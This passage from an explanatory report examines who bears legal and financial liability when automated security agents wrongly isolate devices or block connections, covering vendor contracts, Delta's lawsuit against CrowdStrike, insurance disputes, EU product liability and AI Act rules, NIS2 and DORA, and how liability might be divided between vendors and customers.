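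Responsibility for the consequences is harder to assign in this way because they also depend on the vendor and the managed service. An owner can reasonably be held responsible only if the owner can reduce the agent's authority without the vendor's consent, read the full log, and reject or delay an update. The company can test this during normal operations by asking the owner to make the agent seek approval for every isolation. The owner does not control the agent if this change takes three days and requires a support ticket.

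The reply works less well for a small company whose only real power is to cancel its contract. Its suppliers would also have to name people, so that someone at the vendor is accountable for the September update and someone at the managed service is accountable for leaving one analyst with forty customers. Whether any of them must also pay for the late accounts depends on the law and the contracts.

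## Who is liable when automated defence causes harm

If an automated defence product takes a company's finance laptop offline overnight and its accounts are late as a result, the company will probably bear most of the cost. Security vendors' standard contracts exclude liability for most such losses. The laws that override these contracts mainly protect people who suffer injury or property damage, and give little protection to businesses that lose money.

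### What vendors promise in their contracts

CrowdStrike's published terms and conditions exclude liability for lost profits, revenue and data, and for consequential (indirect) losses. They cap liability for other losses at the customer's fees for the product over the subscription. If a company paid $60,000 for a year and a faulty action by the product cost it $800,000 in lost sales and $100,000 in technicians' pay, it could not claim the lost sales. The cap would limit its claim for the technicians' pay to $60,000, about 7% of its total loss.

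The customer might not recover even that. CrowdStrike promises that the product will work largely as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, the customer's only remedy is a fix or a refund for the unused part of the subscription. An agent that isolates a harmless laptop may still be working as described, because CrowdStrike is unlikely to promise in its documentation that every verdict will be correct. CrowdStrike also accepts no responsibility for threats the product misses.

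The terms contain no clause on AI or automated actions, so the same limits apply whether a person, a fixed rule or an agent chose the action. The published version may not match what customers sign today, because it is undated and still refers to the EU–US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer arrangement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. Large customers also often negotiate their own terms.

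Some managed services do address automatic actions. BT, the British telecoms company, sells a service based on CrowdStrike's software in which BT's security operations centre (SOC) can automatically quarantine a compromised device. The customer first signs a policy that lists the devices BT may act on, and BT disclaims responsibility for the impact on them. The customer must also repair a quarantined device and confirm this before BT releases it. But after a false positive there is nothing to repair, so the customer should agree on a separate way to get the device back.

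When an agent sends commands to another company's product, it can cause harm that neither vendor's contract covers. The terms of the security vendor SentinelOne, in a copy published by the German reseller QGroup, disclaim liability for outside services that a customer connects to its product. If an agent in one product told another company's firewall to block the wrong address, each vendor could blame the other.

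Microsoft's documentation says its Security Copilot agents act with the autonomy that the customer grants, and the customer's administrator sets their identity and permissions. This is a product description, not a liability clause, but it would help Microsoft argue that the customer chose the risk. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft's August 2026 terms also make customers who hire Microsoft's consultants responsible for testing and deploying any code the consultants leave behind, and for recovering if it fails.

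### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

A contractual cap on liability may not protect a vendor that was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than in an ordinary mistake. Courts in many US states refuse to enforce some limits on liability in such cases. Delta Air Lines is testing this in Georgia, where it sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 over a faulty update released that July.

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its losses at $550 million, although Gizmodo notes that the airline saved $50 million on fuel. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without staging the release or doing even minimal testing, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and its refusal of help.

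On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. She pointed to Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also let Delta pursue a claim of computer trespass, which is unauthorised interference with a computer. CrowdStrike argues that its contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, but ch-aviation reports that the court found Delta's allegations of unauthorised access sufficient for the case to continue.

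News reports disagree about how much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike the judge allowed to proceed. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta can pursue much of it. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw out the most serious allegations, including fraud and product liability. ch-aviation mentions only two claims that did not go forward, both of which Delta had withdrawn. All three report that the central dispute continues, and no later ruling on it appears to be public.

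At this stage, a Georgia court considers only whether the plaintiff could possibly win if its allegations are true, so the decision did not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Even if Delta wins, it might recover little of its claimed loss. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages under Georgia law to be a few million dollars, according to 2LT, and $5 million would be less than 1% of what Delta claims it lost.

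A final judgment could clarify whether it is grossly negligent to send an untested update to every customer at once. That would matter for security agents, because a vendor can release a new model in the same way. It would be much less relevant to a carefully tested agent that still isolated the wrong server, because every detector makes some mistakes and one mistake is weak evidence of carelessness.

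Delta's case also shows why customers look to contracts first. Under the economic loss rule, American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence claims. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of unauthorised access sue, but it rules out claims for negligently designed software. The US has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the outcome depends mostly on the contract and state law.

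People outside the contract have even less to rely on. Air passengers sued CrowdStrike and lost, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, affirmed the judgment without giving reasons. Passengers are also suing Delta, alleging that it wrongly refused full refunds. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that a US government investigation of the airline ended only this year. The organisation that runs the product can therefore face claims and government investigations long before it recovers anything from the vendor.

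### Insurance

A customer can insure against some of these losses, but whether the insurer pays depends on how the policy defines the cause and the loss. If a policy covers only attacks, the insurer might not pay when a defensive product shuts down a healthy network. Many cyber policies also cover system failures, sometimes only after a waiting period of several hours.

The best-documented disputes involve airlines. United Airlines claimed on its cyber policy for losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and the insurer argued in federal court that it owes nothing because other parties have already fully compensated United (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

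Southwest Airlines has done better in a dispute over an earlier disruption that affected about 475,000 customers. Its insurer Liberty had agreed to pay up to $10 million once losses passed $50 million, then argued that the covered losses never reached that level. In January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a Texas court broadly interpreted the policy's definition of loss in Southwest's favour. The policy covered losses that would not have occurred "but for" the failure. Under such wording, a company might recover the cost of refunds as well as lost sales.

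Accepting compensation from a vendor can complicate an insurance claim. An insurer that pays a loss can normally try to recover the money from whoever caused it. After the outage, CrowdStrike offered some customers a "Customer Commitment Package" that required them to give up all claims over the incident, including claims their insurers could bring in their place. A customer should therefore ask its insurer before accepting such an offer.

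None of these disputes involves an AI agent. A customer that lets an agent act alone should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers mistaken containment actions, including those the customer's own settings allowed.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists AI systems among the products the directive covers.

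The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. Older software that is substantially changed can count as a new product, so a major model update after that date might bring a security agent under the new rules.

Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim. The table shows how the rules apply to some possible effects of a wrong containment action.

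| Effect of a wrong action | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers an injury because an agent isolates a hospital device | Yes, if a defect in the product caused the injury |
| A person suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Yes, on the same condition |
| An agent deletes a person's family photographs | Yes, if the person did not use the files for work |
| An agent deletes a company's customer records | No |
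| A shop loses a day's sales | No |

A business's own downtime therefore falls outside the Directive. A self-employed shopkeeper is a natural person but still can't recover lost sales under the Directive, because purely financial loss does not count as damage.

The Directive removes some of the obstacles for injured people that businesses face. A manufacturer can't exclude or cap this liability by contract. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The patient would still have to connect the injury to a defect, and a wrong verdict from a security product does not automatically make the product defective. The hospital might also share responsibility if it let the agent act on a device that needed an exemption.

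### Security products under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III.

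Annex III includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cyber security, so an agent intended only to defend a power company's network would probably not be covered. The Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction for critical infrastructure, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

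The draft also excludes some security products that use biometric data, such as a person's typing rhythm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists biometric systems used solely for cyber security among those outside the high-risk use of remote identification. Most security products therefore probably fall outside the class, but three things could bring one back in:

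- The product may have another purpose. If an employer also used it to evaluate how staff behave at work, it could fall under Annex III's section on employment.
- It may be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the Commission's separate guidance on Annex I treats AI used for cyber security as potentially in scope, with attention to whether its failure could create or amplify a hazard.
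- Its failure may endanger people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, provides that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety qualify as safety components.

The third possibility casts some doubt on recital 55. An agent that wrongly isolated the controllers at a waterworks could endanger people even though its only purpose was security. The Commission published its draft in May, before the EU adopted the amendment, and a recital can't override an article of the law. The exclusion will probably survive, because the amendment was meant to keep the high-risk class from growing too wide, but a vendor that sells to water companies can't be certain of that.

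If a security agent were high-risk, Article 14 would require its provider to design it so that people could oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, watching for automation bias, and being able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop could be enough. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but an analyst who monitors forty customers might still lack the time.

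The amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A breach of the Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not itself entitle a business to compensation for a wrong action. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

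### What management remains responsible for

Two other EU laws make an organisation's leaders responsible for its security. NIS2, a directive from 2022, covers sectors such as energy, health and transport. Management must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee their use and take training, and can be held liable if the organisation breaches the directive. DORA, a regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms, has applied since January 2025. It gives management ultimate responsibility for the firm's technology risk.

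Buying an autonomous product does not transfer these duties to the vendor. DORA explicitly keeps a financial firm fully responsible for compliance when it relies on an outside technology provider. Under NIS2, a board that let an untested agent isolate any server could struggle to show that it had overseen the risk. But the duty is to manage risk properly, so a single mistake by a well-tested agent would not necessarily breach it.

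The same duty can also count against a company that is too cautious about automation. NIS2 requires measures that are appropriate to the risk and take account of the state of the art. If automatic containment became standard in a sector, a company that required a manager to approve every action, even overnight, might have to justify that choice.

A mistaken action can also create a duty to report. NIS2 defines an incident broadly enough to include an outage that no attacker caused. If an agent severely disrupted a hospital's services, the hospital might have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The hospital would need to find out quickly what the agent had done, which is another reason to keep the records that show who made the decision.

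### Systems the customer does not own

An organisation can legally block an intruder's address on its own firewall, because that changes only its own network. It generally can't legally break into the intruder's server to delete stolen files or shut it down. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and has no general exception for victims who retaliate. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also makes unauthorised access a crime.

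This limit also has a practical justification. Intruders often work through machines they have taken over, so the server behind an attack may belong to an unsuspecting business, such as a dentist's surgery. An agent that disabled the server could harm a second victim and leave the intruder free to use another machine.

Vendors put the same limit in their contracts. CrowdStrike forbids customers to use its products to bypass the security of another party's network. Customers must also promise that they own or have the right to use the systems where they install the software, that they control those systems, and that they have authorised CrowdStrike to access them. If an agent isolated a machine outside that permission, the customer could breach the contract as well as risk breaking the law.

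A company can normally refuse a contractor's laptop or an employee's own phone access to its network. But it needs the owner's clear permission before wiping the device, because the device and much of its data belong to someone else. It is safest to give the agent no commands that reach beyond the company's own systems, since it can misidentify a machine's owner and act before anyone corrects it.

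### A supplier loses a day's trade

Suppose a retailer orders packaging from a wholesaler through a direct connection between their computers. At 08:00 the retailer's agent mistakes a burst of stock updates for an attack and blocks the wholesaler's address. By the time staff lift the block at 18:00, the retailer's shops have bought packaging from a rival and the wholesaler has lost $20,000 in profit.

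The retailer blocked traffic on its own network, which it was entitled to do, so the wholesaler probably has no complaint of unlawful access. The wholesaler's other options are below.

| Who claims from whom | Possible basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler from retailer | A promise in the supply contract to place orders or keep the connection open | The contract may contain no such promise |
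| Wholesaler from vendor | Negligence | They have no contract, and the loss is purely financial |
| Retailer from vendor, after paying the wholesaler | The contract for the security product | The vendor excludes consequential loss and limits the remedy to a fix or refund |
| Retailer from the managed service that runs the agent | The service contract | The retailer may have accepted the risk of automatic actions |
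| Wholesaler from its own insurer | Cover for failures at another company | The policy may not include it, or may have a waiting period |

If the supply contract promised a working connection, the retailer might owe the wholesaler $20,000 and recover nothing from the vendor. Without that promise, the wholesaler would probably bear the loss, although it did nothing wrong and had no say in the agent's settings. Insurance might help only a little, because a policy with an eight-hour waiting period might cover just the last two of the ten hours, or about $4,000 if the loss was spread evenly.

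The answer can vary by country. English and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to someone who has no contract with the defendant, while French law is more open to such claims. The wholesaler could not claim under the EU's product liability rules in any member state, because it is a company and has suffered only financial loss.

The wholesaler's best protection is a contract clause agreed in advance. The retailer could promise to answer a dedicated phone number at any hour and to restore a wrongly blocked connection within an hour of a call, or pay a fixed sum for each further hour. The wholesaler would then not have to prove negligence, and the retailer would have a financial reason to ask what its agent might do to suppliers.

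### Whether vendors or customers should bear more of the loss

The argument for placing more liability on vendors is that they have more control over the model than customers do. The vendor trains or chooses the model, decides when to update it, and sees results from many customers. A customer can't inspect the model and may not know that it has changed. If the vendor pays little when an update goes wrong, it has less reason to delay the release for more testing.

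Customers also find it hard to choose the safer product. CrowdStrike's terms forbid competitive benchmarking and the publication of performance data, although a customer may compare products for its own use. If one customer discovers that an agent often isolates the wrong machines, the next buyer might therefore never find out. A vendor that had to pay for those mistakes would have a reason to reduce them even if buyers never heard about them.

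A vendor that trusts its own accuracy figures could afford to pay for the harm its product's mistakes cause. If 99% of containment actions are right and a mistaken one costs $2,000, this would cost an average of $20 per action, which the vendor could add to the price. Covering servers would be much harder, because a single mistake might cost $500,000.

Vendors can reply that one fault may harm thousands of customers on the same day. Three losses as large as the one Delta claims would total $1.65 billion, more than CrowdStrike's revenue for a quarter. Unlimited liability could bankrupt a vendor just when its customers needed it to repair their computers, and most customers might then collect little. It could also drive smaller vendors out of the market, leaving more organisations dependent on the same few products.

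Making the vendor fully liable for only one kind of mistake would distort what the agent does. In the earlier laptop example, the agent should isolate the laptop once the chance of an attack exceeded about 1%, because a missed attack cost $200,000 and a mistaken isolation cost $2,000. Suppose the law made the vendor pay the full $2,000 for a mistaken isolation but only $2,000 for a missed attack. The vendor would then save money by raising the threshold to 50%. Its agent would leave a laptop online at a 40% chance of attack, exposing the customer to an expected loss of $80,000 to avoid an expected $1,200 in disruption.

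The customer bears both kinds of loss, which gives it a better reason to set the right threshold. It also knows things the vendor doesn't, such as which server runs payroll and which supplier has no other way to send orders. A customer that could recover every loss might take less care over exemptions and backups. CrowdStrike's complaint about Delta's outdated systems is partly this argument, although CrowdStrike has a strong interest in making it.

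These arguments support dividing liability according to what the vendor and the customer each control. The vendor would pay if it released an untested update, if its product ignored the customer's settings, or if a command to reverse an action failed. The customer would pay for mistakes that a tested product made within the authority the customer gave it. A cap of several times the annual fee would give the vendor an incentive to prevent harm without letting one serious failure bankrupt it. The same cap could apply to mistaken actions and to missed attacks that the vendor's carelessness caused.

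A large bank might negotiate such terms, but a small company usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract or buy elsewhere. For small customers, the change would probably have to come from legislation, or from insurers that charge less for products whose vendors accept some of the risk. Neither would automatically help the wholesaler, whose claim depends on its contract with the retailer, not on the retailer's contract with the vendor.
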